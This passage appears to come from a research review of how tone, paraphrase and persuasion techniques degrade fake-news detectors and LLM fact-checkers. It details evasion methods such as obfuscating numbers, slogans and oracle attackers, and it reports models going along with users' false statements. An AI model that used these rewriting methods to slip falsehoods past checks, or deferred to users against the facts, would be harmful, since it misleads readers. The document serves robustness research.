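SheepDog's performance may have collapsed on the neutral GossipCop articles because a language model wrote them. The idea that neutral wording makes articles look real does not explain the collapse. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that classifiers tend to call machine-written text fake whether or not it is true. If SheepDog does this, it would reject the neutral versions because they are machine-written.

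The idea that SheepDog simply labels machine-written text as fake doesn't fit the evidence very well. Its training data contained machine rewrites of both real and fake articles, including some in a neutral tone, so signs of machine writing should not have helped it predict the label. In the first test by Tahmasebi and colleagues, SheepDog had an F1 of 70.6 on machine-written emotional versions of GossipCop articles. It would have scored about 33 if it had labeled all machine-written text as fake.

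In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite every test article in four versions, expressing joy, anger, sadness and happiness. They averaged SheepDog's accuracy over ten training runs. On GossipCop, accuracy barely changed, at 75.9% on the originals and between 74.7% and 76.0% on the emotional versions. On LUN it fell from 92.6% to between 85.9% and 88.4%, and on PolitiFact from 88.8% to 84.2% for anger, 79.9% for sadness, 76.1% for joy and 71.7% for happiness.

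None of these rewrites was neutral, so something specific to the neutral versions could still be responsible. The neutral chef story, for example, adds "reportedly" and "according to sources", and a classifier trained on celebrity gossip might well have learned to associate such phrases with fake stories. The test may also have gone wrong, since Tahmasebi and colleagues ran their sentiment experiments only once. Until someone repeats the test, the 7% figure is best treated as unexplained.

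Machine paraphrasing can itself make classifiers perform worse. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three language models paraphrase COVID-19 items without asking them to change the tone. All 17 classifiers they tested did worse on the paraphrases. BERT's F1 fell from 93.0 to 92.2, 90.2 or 87.7, depending on which model did the paraphrasing. Results were mixed on LIAR, a collection of politicians' statements with six possible labels, but the classifiers scored so low on the original statements that there was little room to measure an effect.

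Das and Dodge suggest that accidental shifts in sentiment may explain some of the failures. In one example, Llama's paraphrase changed a fake item from mostly negative to slightly positive, and BERT then accepted it. They also found that sentiment changed substantially in about 7% of the GPT paraphrases of COVID-19 items, even though an automatic measure often rated the meaning as nearly the same. They did not check whether classifiers got those same items wrong, and they call for a fuller study.

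Plain paraphrasing causes a loss of one to five points. RoBERTa lost 21.5 points on PolitiFact, so the change in tone probably accounts for most of its drop. Llama lost only about five points, so paraphrasing alone could account for much of its drop.

### Ninety articles and one checker

PolitiFact's test set has 45 real and 45 fake articles, so one changed verdict moves accuracy by more than a percentage point. Singh and colleagues calculate that an accuracy of 74% on these articles has a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 82%. For example, SheepDog's scores for "joy" and "happiness" differ by 4.4 points in Guo, He and colleagues' results, although the two instructions are nearly the same.

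Scores for the same classifier also vary between research groups. Tahmasebi and colleagues measured RoBERTa's F1 on the unmodified PolitiFact test set at 81.3, while Wu and colleagues measured it at 87.4, although both averaged over ten runs. This six-point gap is as large as many of the effects reported in this literature.

On PolitiFact, neutral wording evaded detection in 10 of 22 cases (95% interval about 27% to 65%), and negative wording did in 2 of 22 (about 3% to 28%). This difference is probably real, especially since the much larger GossipCop set shows the same pattern. The difference between neutral and positive wording on PolitiFact, 10 cases against 4, would be weak evidence on its own.

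The expert's check was also small, covering 30 rewritten articles. The facts survived in 10 of 10 neutral versions, 8 of 10 positive ones and 7 of 10 negative ones. The neutral result is encouraging, but with only 10 articles, the true rate could still be around 70%.

The first test used the two kinds of rewrite in which the expert found errors. A fake article with an altered fact is normally still fake, so errors in the positive rewrites matter less. But if three in ten negative rewrites changed a fact, usually in a quotation, about 14 of the 45 real articles in that test had the wrong label, and classifiers that rejected them were marked wrong. RoBERTa cannot check quotations against what was originally said, so these labels probably explain little of its drop, but they make the size of the drop hard to interpret.

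Neutral rewriting can also change a claim without replacing any fact outright. In the original chef story, the president had not used the chef's talents "even once" and had eaten fast food at every meal. In the neutral version, he has a "consistent preference for fast food" that limits the chef's opportunities. The neutral version is milder and easier to believe, and a reader who believed it would be less wrong. Some fakes may have passed as real because their neutral versions claimed less.

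Stricter rewriting gives quite different results. For *MANTIS* (2026), a team at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University and other institutions used GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, and told it to copy quotations word for word and add no new facts. Two people checked 60 pairs and agreed that 58 had kept their factual claims. In the emotion test, the model made the fake articles neutral and the real ones more emotional. The table shows accuracy before and after rewriting.

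| Classifier | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.9% → 90.0% | 74.3% → 73.3% |
| SheepDog | 87.8% → 85.6% | 76.3% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 72.2% → 60.0% | 55.9% → 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, zero-shot | 80.0% → 68.9% | 60.6% → 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, zero-shot | 81.1% → 63.3% | 60.2% → 58.9% |

RoBERTa lost nothing here, though it lost more than 20 points of F1 on PolitiFact in the earlier study. The two tests changed sentiment in different directions, so they are not exact repeats, but the contrast suggests that much of RoBERTa's earlier loss came from heavier rewriting. The zero-shot models did lose performance, and the newest of them, DeepSeek's 2026 model, lost 18 points on PolitiFact. This supports the view that zero-shot models rely on emotion, though it doesn't show how much of the loss came from labeling neutral fakes as real and how much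 from labeling emotional real articles as fake.

The test also can't settle the puzzle about SheepDog, because it made only the fake articles neutral. A classifier that labeled every neutral article fake would have scored very well on them.

### Removing the tone before judging

Tahmasebi and colleagues' own classifier, AdSent, removes sentiment from articles. A language model rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, and the researchers fine-tune a large language model on the neutral versions with the original labels, so that it can't learn to link emotion with fake news. AdSent also neutralises each new article before classifying it, so it should only have to judge one tone, whereas SheepDog trains on each article in several tones and learns to give them all the same verdict.

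The table compares the two classifiers on macro F1. For the LUN rows, the researchers trained both on PolitiFact and tested them on LUN without further training.

| Test material | SheepDog | AdSent |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, original | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| PolitiFact, neutral | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| PolitiFact, restyled as other publishers (four sets) | 79.9 to 82.4 | 84.4 to 87.7 |
| GossipCop, neutral | 39.6 | 78.3 |
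| LUN, original | 66.3 | 75.1 |
| LUN, neutral | 59.7 | 70.3 |

On neutral GossipCop articles, AdSent correctly classified 89% of the real ones and 72% of the fakes, whereas SheepDog labeled far too many articles fake and the zero-shot models labeled far too many real. AdSent also beat SheepDog on the publisher styles that SheepDog's designers had invented, but its lead of four or five points there amounts to only four or five articles. The LUN result is more reliable because it comes from 1,500 articles.

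It is not clear how much of AdSent's advantage over SheepDog comes from neutralising, because AdSent starts from a much larger language model than SheepDog, which uses RoBERTa. As part of a test of its own method, *MANTIS* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unaltered articles only. Under the paper's emotion rewrites, this Llama model scored an F1 of 91.8 on PolitiFact and 76.2 on GossipCop, while AdSent scored 92.2 and 74.6. A fair test would train the same model with and without neutralising, which the comparison with SheepDog does not do.

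*MANTIS* also found that AdSent's advantage depends on the dataset. It measured the share of initially correct verdicts that at least one of three rewrites overturned. The rewrites changed an article's style, its emotion, or how hard it tried to get attention. On PolitiFact the share was 8.6% for AdSent and 16.5% for SheepDog, while on GossipCop it was 12.9% for AdSent and 8.6% for SheepDog. AdSent's accuracy on GossipCop fell from 79.4% on the original articles to 74.8% after the emotion rewrites. That drop may be misleading, because the 79.4% and the corresponding F1 score match, to two decimal places, the figures Tahmasebi and colleagues reported for neutral GossipCop articles. *MANTIS* may have copied them from there.

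Neutralising articles also has drawbacks. AdSent rewrites each article before judging it, and on a Chinese test collection it used 14 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 10 minutes for the *MANTIS* classifier. Rewriting also seems to remove information besides tone. AdSent's F1 on LUN fell from 75.1 to 70.3 when it was given articles that had already been neutralised, but it should have stayed the same if rewriting removed only tone.

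The method also cannot supply missing facts. Without its emotional wording, "Disgusting: the flu vaccine contains a sinister tracking microchip!" still makes the same basic claim, which a classifier can reject only if it knows something about vaccines or has learned some other cue. The classifier can still use the topic, the names in the article and any attention-grabbing wording or format as shortcuts. Neutralising also removes whatever real evidence tone provides, and if the rewriting model softens a wild claim, as in the chef story, the classifier judges a more reasonable claim than the one readers will see.

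Two newer methods do not rewrite articles when classifying them. One of them, *MANTIS*, trains on each original article together with whichever of six rewrites it currently handles worst. This cut the share of overturned verdicts to 5.1% on GossipCop and 7.5% on PolitiFact. When the team chose the rewrite at random instead, the shares were 9.0% and 9.8%, so picking the hardest version accounts for a good part of the gain.

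Guo, He and colleagues extended SheepDog by giving it a paragraph of background from GPT-4o along with the article. Most gains were between one and four points on PolitiFact and between one and two on LUN, but the method did slightly worse than SheepDog on angry articles from PolitiFact. GPT-4o wrote the background from the original article, before the emotional rewriting. In practice, a classifier would normally have only the rewritten article, so the background would come from text with the misleading tone, and the gains might be smaller.

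## Tests that add persuasion techniques to factual claims

Most of the tests on news articles gave classifiers no evidence to check a story against, so those tests can't show whether evidence protects a classifier from misleading wording. Leite and colleagues tested this by adding one persuasion technique at a time to short factual claims and measuring how well classifiers did with and without the relevant Wikipedia passages.

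### From 23 techniques to 15

The test used 6,666 claims from FEVER and 7,389 from FEVEROUS, roughly half of them true. Leite and colleagues left out claims that the evidence can't settle, so their classifiers chose only between true and false.

Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, rewrote each claim once for each of the 23 persuasion techniques on the European Commission's list. Its instructions were to keep the facts and roughly the same length. For example, one false claim is that Drake's "One Dance" was his first number one single in 34 countries (according to the evidence, it was 15). The "appeal to popularity" version adds that everyone is celebrating the achievement.

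A trained annotator then read 690 rewrites, 30 for each technique, and judged each one true, false or impossible to verify from the evidence. Leite and colleagues dropped the eight techniques for which no more than 80% of the rewrites kept the original label. Appeals to fear did worst, with 28 of 30 rewrites impossible to verify. Of the 450 rewrites that used the other 15 techniques, 406 kept their label, 37 became unverifiable, and 7 switched between true and false.

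Dropping appeals to fear removed much of the emotional part of the list. Of the 15 remaining techniques, loaded language is the closest to emotional wording, so the test provides little evidence about frightening claims.

Leite and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained one version of each model on claims alone and another that also received the passages that human annotators had marked as settling the claim. The table shows the accuracy of the versions that received this evidence. "Random technique" is the blind attacker's result, and "worst of 15" is the oracle attacker's.

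| Classifier and claims | Original | Neutral paraphrase | Random technique | Worst of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 91.2% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVER | 90.3% | 86.7% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B, FEVER | 91.4% | 87.6% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 88.2% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 83.8% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 88.1% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

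A neutral paraphrase lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER by 3.1 points, while a random persuasion technique lowered it by 17.9, so about 15 points of the larger drop came from the added persuasion rather than the rewording. Without evidence, RoBERTa's accuracy after a random technique was 68.2% on FEVER and 57.5% on FEVEROUS. The FEVEROUS figure is only slightly better than always answering "true".

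### Evidence moves the errors to true claims

Accuracy does not show the large difference between how often false claims are classified as true and how often true claims are classified as false. Leite and colleagues reported the two rates separately for RoBERTa.

| | FEVER, claim alone | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim alone | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate, random technique | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
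| Sabotage rate, random technique | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| Evasion rate, worst of 15 | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 43.4% |
| Sabotage rate, worst of 15 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Giving a classifier evidence protects well against false claims in persuasive wording, unless an attacker can pick the best of many rewrites, but it also makes the classifier reject many more true claims. If RoBERTa gets 100 false and 100 true FEVER claims right, and someone then adds a random persuasion technique to each, RoBERTa without evidence accepts 31 of the false claims and rejects 22 of the true ones. With evidence, it accepts 7 false claims and rejects 39 true ones, so total errors fall only from 53 to 46.

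The likely cause is that the classifier was trained on plainly worded claims. In FEVER, people wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, so true claims tend to be worded like their evidence. If a claim adds that "everyone is celebrating" a chart position, the added phrase matches nothing in the passage, and the classifier seems to treat the mismatch as a sign of falsehood. A strict human checker might sometimes do the same, since the evidence doesn't support the added phrase. Leite and colleagues' annotator ignored such additions and judged only the central factual claim.

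Someone spreading falsehoods has little reason to reword true claims so that a system rejects them. But health agencies, charities and campaigners often write persuasive true claims, and a system with these sabotage rates would reject many of them.

### Vague wording does more than loaded language

The 15 techniques differ enormously in how well they get false claims past RoBERTa. The table gives evasion rates for eight of them.

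| Technique | FEVER, claim alone | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim alone | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 73% | 38% | 65% | 15% |
| Repetition | 33% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Slogan | 74% | 7% | 66% | 18% |
| Flag waving | 51% | 10% | 59% | 6% |
| Appeal to authority | 35% | 7% | 40% | 4% |
| Loaded language | 27% | 4% | 31% | 3% |
| Casting doubt | 18% | 1% | 27% | 3% |
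| Conversation killer | 3% | 1% | 9% | 1% |

Obfuscation replaces specific details with vague ones. One false claim is that Malaysian plover eggs take 50 days to hatch, when the figure in the evidence is about 30. Obfuscation changes the 50 days to "approximately one and a half months". The claim is still false, but a classifier has to convert months into days to find the contradiction, and RoBERTa accepted it.

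Slogans also lose detail, shortening the claims by about nine tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, half the length of a typical claim in the test. Leite and colleagues suggest that repetition instead draws attention to the true part of a claim and away from the false part. When the evasion rates for all 15 techniques are added up, these three account for 58% of the total on FEVER with evidence and 54% on FEVEROUS.

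When the classifier had evidence, loaded language got only 3% to 4% of false claims past it. Leite and colleagues report evasion rates for each technique but only an average rate for sabotage (39% to 45%), so loaded language may still contribute as much to sabotage as any other technique.

The same gap weakens Leite and colleagues' argument that length doesn't drive the results. They cite red herrings, which add about ten tokens to a claim and almost never evade a classifier that is given evidence. But a classifier that rejected every claim with a lot of extra material would produce the same pattern, and its only errors would be rejecting true claims.

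Obfuscation worked less well on FEVEROUS than on FEVER. Leite and colleagues attribute this to FEVEROUS's richer evidence, about four items per claim compared with 1.6 in FEVER. FEVEROUS claims are also longer, so making one detail vague leaves other precise details that the evidence can contradict. The comparison can't separate the effects of richer evidence and longer claims.

Another dataset built from the same claims also suggests that sensational wording doesn't help false claims much. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) used a language model to reframe 191,817 FEVER and FEVEROUS claims in five ways. They then measured how likely a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, given no evidence, rated false claims to be true. The average was 53% for the original wording, 62% when the claim was presented as widely accepted, 59% with emotional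 framing and 43% with sensational framing. The emotional rewrites were mild, though. For example, one called a guitarist "legendary". The model was only slightly more accurate than guessing, so these differences mainly show its biases about style.

Hedged wording has a similar but smaller effect on newer models. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested 11 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Each model had to decide whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim. When a language model rewrote the claims in a more cautious tone, all 11 became more likely to answer "supported". For claims the evidence contradicted, the increase was 2 to 9 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word raised the probability of that answer by 1 to 4 points. Rewriting a true claim to sound more convincing to reviewers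 lowered the probability in all 11 models, by up to 6.5 points.

Few of these shifts were large enough to change a verdict, and most models showed no significant drop in accuracy. Part of the shift is reasonable, because "approximately 46.6%" allows more values than "46.6%" and is therefore easier to support. But the direction of the shifts fits the RoBERTa results, in which vagueness helped false claims and added emphasis probably hurt true ones.

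### Search fails too

In these tests, the classifiers received the right passages automatically. Leite and colleagues tested the search for passages separately, measuring the share of relevant evidence that appeared in the top five results from BM25, which matches keywords, and Contriever, which searches by meaning. The table shows the drop in that share, in percentage points, for each kind of rewrite.

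| Rewrite | Keyword search, FEVER | Meaning-based search, FEVER | Keyword search, FEVEROUS | Meaning-based search, FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random technique | 17.4 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| Obfuscation | 52.8 | 42.0 | 55.5 | 45.1 |
| Slogan | 29.4 | 22.6 | 28.8 | 31.9 |
| Loaded language | 14.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Repetition | 8.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

BM25 gives the most weight to rare words that the claim and the document share, such as names. A claim that includes "flu vaccine" and "microchip" retrieves useful articles, but the paraphrase "a common winter injection contains a small device" shares few rare words with them. Repetition does little harm because the repeated words are already in the query.

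Contriever is less affected by loaded language because an insult or exclamation barely changes what a sentence is about. Obfuscation remains a problem because a vague sentence is roughly equally close to many articles. The 15 techniques ranked similarly by damage under both search methods.

Obfuscation therefore hurts an evidence-based system in both retrieval and classification. On FEVER, its evasion rate was 38% against a classifier given the right passages and 73% against one given no evidence. If wrong passages are about as useful as none, the rate for a complete system forced to answer true or false would probably fall between those two figures. Leite and colleagues didn't run the two steps together, so they have no figure for this.

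### Are the errors real?

The classifiers could not answer "not enough information", so the study could count an error on the 37 unverifiable rewrites even though neither label was right.

About 10% of the rewrites the annotator checked (44 of 450) no longer matched their original label. The average evasion rates with evidence were 7% and 4%, so faulty rewrites could in principle explain all of those evasions. They could explain at most about a quarter of the sabotage (the rejection of true claims), so that finding is better supported.

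For obfuscation, the annotator found 2 of 30 rewrites unverifiable. With a sample that small, the true share could be as high as 21%, but this is still well below the 38% evasion rate on FEVER. It is harder to judge how vague a claim can be before it becomes uncheckable, and the study relied on one person's judgment. Leite and colleagues treat "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" as false because Steven Horsford became majority leader of the Nevada Senate that year and didn't leave the job. But the slogan doesn't mention the Senate, so someone who saw only the slogan could fairly call it uncheckable.

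Wu, Ho and colleagues report that in the scientific study, four researchers judged 82% of a sample of rewrites consistent with the originals but often disagreed about which ones were inconsistent.

Cen applies a stricter rule, under which a rewrite counts as a successful attack only if it fools the classifier and the original false claim can still be recovered from it, including details such as dates and quantities. GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B each rewrote 400 false FEVER claims in five ways, without changing the evidence. The table gives some of the results against two fine-tuned classifiers, counting only claims that the classifier classified correctly before the rewrite.

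| Kind of rewrite, rewriting model | Classifier | Fooled the classifier | Fooled it and kept the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details dropped or weakened, Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | 78.4% | 0.3% |
| Details dropped or weakened, GPT-4.1 | Gemma 7B | 41.1% | 2.1% |
| Conversational wording, GPT-4.1 | Gemma 7B | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| More complex claim, GPT-4.1 | Gemma 7B | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| More complex claim, GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.1% | 51.7% |

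Dropping details loses almost all of its success under this rule, and the remaining 0.3% is a single claim out of 375. Some rewrites keep the original claim and still fool a classifier, as the last row shows. The percentages are approximate because the rule relies on an automatic check, which agreed with human judgments on 87.5% of 400 pairs.

Cen didn't test the persuasion techniques, but the obfuscated plover claim would probably fail Cen's check because it no longer includes "50 days". It passes Leite and colleagues' check because it is still false. Their check is suited to finding out whether the classifier made a mistake, and Cen's to finding out whether a particular falsehood can get through intact.

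### What the worst of 15 means

The classifiers fail almost completely in the worst case largely because each claim gets 15 attempts. On FEVER with evidence, if each technique succeeded independently at its own evasion rate, at least one would get a false claim past the classifier 74% of the time, close to the measured 76%. On FEVEROUS the same calculation gives 57%, but the measured rate was 43%, so the classifier seems to catch some claims there under almost any rewording.

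(The published worst-case figures for RoBERTa on FEVER don't quite fit together. If 76% of the false claims evade and every true claim fails, accuracy should be about 12%, not 16.4%. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.)

An oracle attacker also tends to pick faulty rewrites. With 8% of rewrites unverifiable, about 72% of claims would have at least one unverifiable version among their 15 if the faults were independent. The annotator checked a random sample of rewrites, not the ones the attacker picked, so nobody knows how many of the attacker's picks are valid.

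The random-technique figures better reflect what happens when ordinary people write persuasively, and the worst-case figures give a rough upper limit on what someone with unlimited access to the classifier could achieve.

### Bigger models and systems that search the web

The weakness also appears without fine-tuning on FEVER. In an appendix, Leite and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B as a zero-shot model with evidence. On FEVER, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.1% after a random technique and to 15.3% in the worst case, much like the fine-tuned version. On FEVEROUS, it fell from 78.2% to 69.1% and 14.6%, with the worst case well below the fine-tuned model's 35.4%. The prompt already instructed the model to focus on the central factual claim, so telling a small model to look past the rhetoric doesn't fix the problem.

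Leite and colleagues tested models of up to eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They chose small open models partly because companies change or withdraw proprietary models, which makes results hard to repeat.

Larger systems also become less accurate when claims are reworded without the 23 persuasion techniques. Ou and colleagues tested three fact-checking systems that use language models to search the web. They reworded 1,642 claims to disrupt the systems' search and reasoning. Accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7% for one system, from 77.5% to 61.9% for another and from 66.1% to 51.1% for the third. Typos and similar small changes reduced accuracy less.

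The attacker in that test refined each claim over several rounds against a stand-in fact-checker, so the attack was closer to worst-case than random. The stand-in was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, with web search. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the unaltered claims, partly because it could often find a published fact-check of the same claim. On the rewritten claims, its accuracy fell to 57.4%.

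### Restating the claim before checking it

One defence is to put a claim into plain words before checking it. *TEMPER* (2026) suggests this may help, although it tests quantitative problems and not factual claims. Emotional wording lowered the scores of eighteen models by 2 to 10 percentage points. The effect was smaller for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, at between 1% and 3%. Rewriting the problems in neutral language before the model answered usually brought scores back to within about 3 points of the original.

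Restating a claim can change its meaning, which makes fact-checking harder. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, tested this on claims from conversations, where much of the difficulty comes from casual wording and pronouns. Their method fixes punctuation and capitals and replaces pronouns with names. It then checks whether the old and new versions imply each other, and keeps the old version if they don't. With the correct evidence supplied, this raised a classifier's macro F1 from 61.1 to 62.9. When a language model did all the rewriting in one step, the score fell to 56.9, and most of the loss was on false claims. Their check accepted fewer than 1% of those rewrites.

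One way round this is to use the restated claim only for searching. *SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) splits a claim into separate facts, searches for each one, rewords it using what the search found, and searches again. The language model then judges the original claim against the combined evidence. If it judged the reworded claim instead, it could mistake a false claim for a true one, because rewording can correct factual errors.

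They tested the method on 200 claims that players of an online game had written to fool other players. With GPT-4o-mini and meaning-based search, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, or 15 more claims classified correctly. Keyword search gave a similar gain, from 61.5% to 68.5%. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose on both true and false claims, so the method didn't just make the model more likely to label claims false.

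*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on claims with altered numerical expressions made them substantially less vulnerable to such claims. Ou and colleagues propose similar training on pairs of original and reworded claims, as well as checks on the search queries and sources, but they tested neither. Leite and colleagues leave training against persuasion techniques to future work and warn that it may not fully restore robustness.

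None of these defence studies used the persuasion techniques, and restating a claim seems better suited to countering some techniques than others. It can remove wording such as "Disgusting" or "true patriots know", which might help classifiers accept persuasively worded true claims, but it can't recover a date or name that the writer left out unless the search happens to find the right article.

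## General-purpose language models as judges of truth

Tone changes a zero-shot model's verdicts, as it did for the small Llama and Qwen models on rewritten news articles. Such a model can't have learned shortcuts from fine-tuning, so the cause must lie in its general training or in how it handles the text of a prompt.

### How a verdict forms

A developer gives the model a text and asks a question about it, such as whether it is real or fake. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the verdict is the more probable of the two answers. Singh and colleagues recorded the leading answer after each layer, or stage, of the model's calculation. They put the article first, then the question with options A and B, and varied which letter meant "real" because models tend to favour A.

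Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 32 layers, produced no usable answer before about layer 22. Its confidence then rose above its accuracy before falling again in the last few layers. On the original LUN articles, the model was right 86.9% of the time, and its confidence matched its accuracy to within two points on average. When the articles were restyled to resemble those of other publishers, accuracy fell to 37% on the worst set, while confidence in the upper layers stayed near 95%. The most damaging sets restyled true articles as the National Enquirer, the style that also hurt RoBERTa most.

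Reading a model's layers shows when its answer appears, but not which words produced it. Wording probably affects the answer partly through association. A model's general training includes a lot of text in which capital letters and words like "shocking" appear near hoaxes and near people debunking them, so lurid wording may raise the probability of "fake" even though nobody labelled that text as true or false.

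Language models can also misjudge a claim because they defer to the speaker. Developers train chat models to use what a user tells them, which helps when the user says their flight has moved to Tuesday but is harmful when the user says that London is the capital of France. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) cites work by Bajaj and Tiganj in which models more readily accepted claims from self-declared experts, even when the claims were wrong.

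Wording also matters more when the model knows little about the subject. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was much better at separating true claims from false ones when it had some knowledge of the topic. In *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, GPT-4o (2024) correctly answered 78% of 70 questions from before its training cutoff and 71% of 70 later ones. The difference is only five questions, which is weak evidence by itself. Models in use in December 2026 have more recent training data but the same kind of gap for claims about the previous week.

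### Real celebrity stories flagged as fake

If models associate vivid writing with falsehood, they should wrongly flag a lot of true celebrity news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested this on 1,421 real entertainment articles and 379 real hard news articles from GossipCop, where hard news means public affairs reported in an impersonal style. DeepSeek-V3.2 sorted the articles by genre, and its labels agreed with those of two human coders on 93% of a sample. Four models then judged each article from its text alone. All four came out in the winter of 2025–26, and their makers have since replaced them, but they are much closer to current systems than the models in most tests of tone.

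Lai also tested whether style was responsible. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote 50 of the real entertainment stories as hard news, keeping the core claims, and the four models judged both versions.

| Model | Entertainment stories called fake | Hard news called fake | Of 50 entertainment stories, called fake before → after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 5 → 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11 → 16 |

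Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash called very few real articles fake and showed no clear difference between the genres. Because the comparison used only real articles, a model that called everything real would have made no errors, so this result is not enough to show that they are better judges.

If tone alone explained the gap, the rewriting should have cleared many of the flagged stories. After it, DeepSeek cleared three of the five stories it had flagged but labeled three others fake, while GPT-5.2 cleared two and labeled seven others fake. Lai concludes that style may have a marginal effect but does not sufficiently explain the gap.

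That seems right, but 50 stories are too few to rule out a moderate effect of tone. DeepSeek's gap between the genres was about ten points, or five stories in 50. It had flagged only five stories before rewriting, so rewriting would have had to clear all of them to match that gap. A split at least as uneven as GPT-5.2's two against seven would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

The verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran the 249 stories that DeepSeek had wrongly flagged as fake, using the same prompt, the model classified 94 of them as real, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. At that rate, about two of the five flagged stories in the rewriting test would have been classified as real without any rewriting.

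Lai then read the one-sentence reasons that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 of their errors. In 29 cases the reason treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, in 21 it treated entertainment reporting as inherently weak, and in 6 it did both. The other 29 fitted neither pattern. A stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, but these two would still apply if, for example, a divorce story were rewritten in the style of a news agency.

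An instruction can help some models. Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker specialising in entertainment news corrected 77 of the 155 errors that persisted on the second run. The share of fake entertainment stories it caught rose from 51.3% to 53.9%, so it hadn't simply become more lenient. In a small pilot, the same instruction corrected 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 errors but caused 7 new ones. Even with the instruction, DeepSeek missed nearly half the fake stories. That is a poor result for a recent model, probably because an article's text provides little evidence about a celebrity's private life.

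### Nineteen ways to state the same falsehood

A news article has many features besides tone. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, used single facts instead, so that they could change the wording while keeping the claim the same. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each correct answer with a wrong one (such as London for Paris), and used templates to state each falsehood in 19 ways. The wordings varied in grammatical form, the source given for the information, how certain the speaker sounded, and tone.

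After each statement the model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. It counted as following the statement only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. Asking both ways matters because some models tend to answer "no" to everything. The researchers dropped facts that a model got wrong without any statement, and calculated

context-following rate = answers that follow the false statement / (answers that follow it + answers that keep to the truth)

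They then ranked the 19 wordings for each of 16 models and tested which ones ranked higher or lower than they would at random.

| Dimension | Followed more | Followed less | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Command ("Remember that…"), supposition ("Suppose…") | Counterfactual, question | Plain statement, background assumption, if–then statement |
| Source | Appeal to authority | Someone else's belief ("My brother believes…") | Hearsay |
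| Certainty | – | Weak ("might be") | Strong ("definitely") |
| Tone | Childlike, formal, emotional | – | Informal, poetic, sarcastic, social media |

Each dimension affected the models' answers in at least some cases, so tone is not special. Much of the pattern is sensible. "My brother believes the capital is London" is poor evidence about France, and a careful reader, like the models, would give it less weight than a citation. The result for suppositions is also not clearly gullibility, because someone who begins "Suppose London is the capital of France" may want an answer that accepts the premise.

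The emotional result needs careful interpretation because the sample sentence, "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!", is also a command, and commands worked without any emotion. If the other emotional templates are similar, the test can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of a command. The rankings also show only the order of the wordings, not how many more falsehoods the models accepted with each one.

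Emotional wording made small zero-shot models more likely to call a news article fake, but in this test it made models more likely to go along with a false statement. The two results are compatible. In the news tests the model judges the text, and emotional style counts against it. Here the text comes from the user, and the model has to decide how far to go along with it. Anyone who pastes a claim into a chatbot and adds "this is true, isn't it?" combines the two situations.

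All of the statements were false, so a model that ignored everything users told it would have scored perfectly. The templates were also artificial. The 16 models (Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3) date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most about 30 billion parameters, so they are small and old compared with the leading systems of December 2026.

### Word associations in ratings of news outlets

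Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked whether models judge reliability by reasoning about content or by association. Six models, released between 2024 and early 2025, rated 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable based on the text of their home pages. The researchers compared these ratings with NewsGuard's, a company whose journalists score sites on accuracy and transparency.

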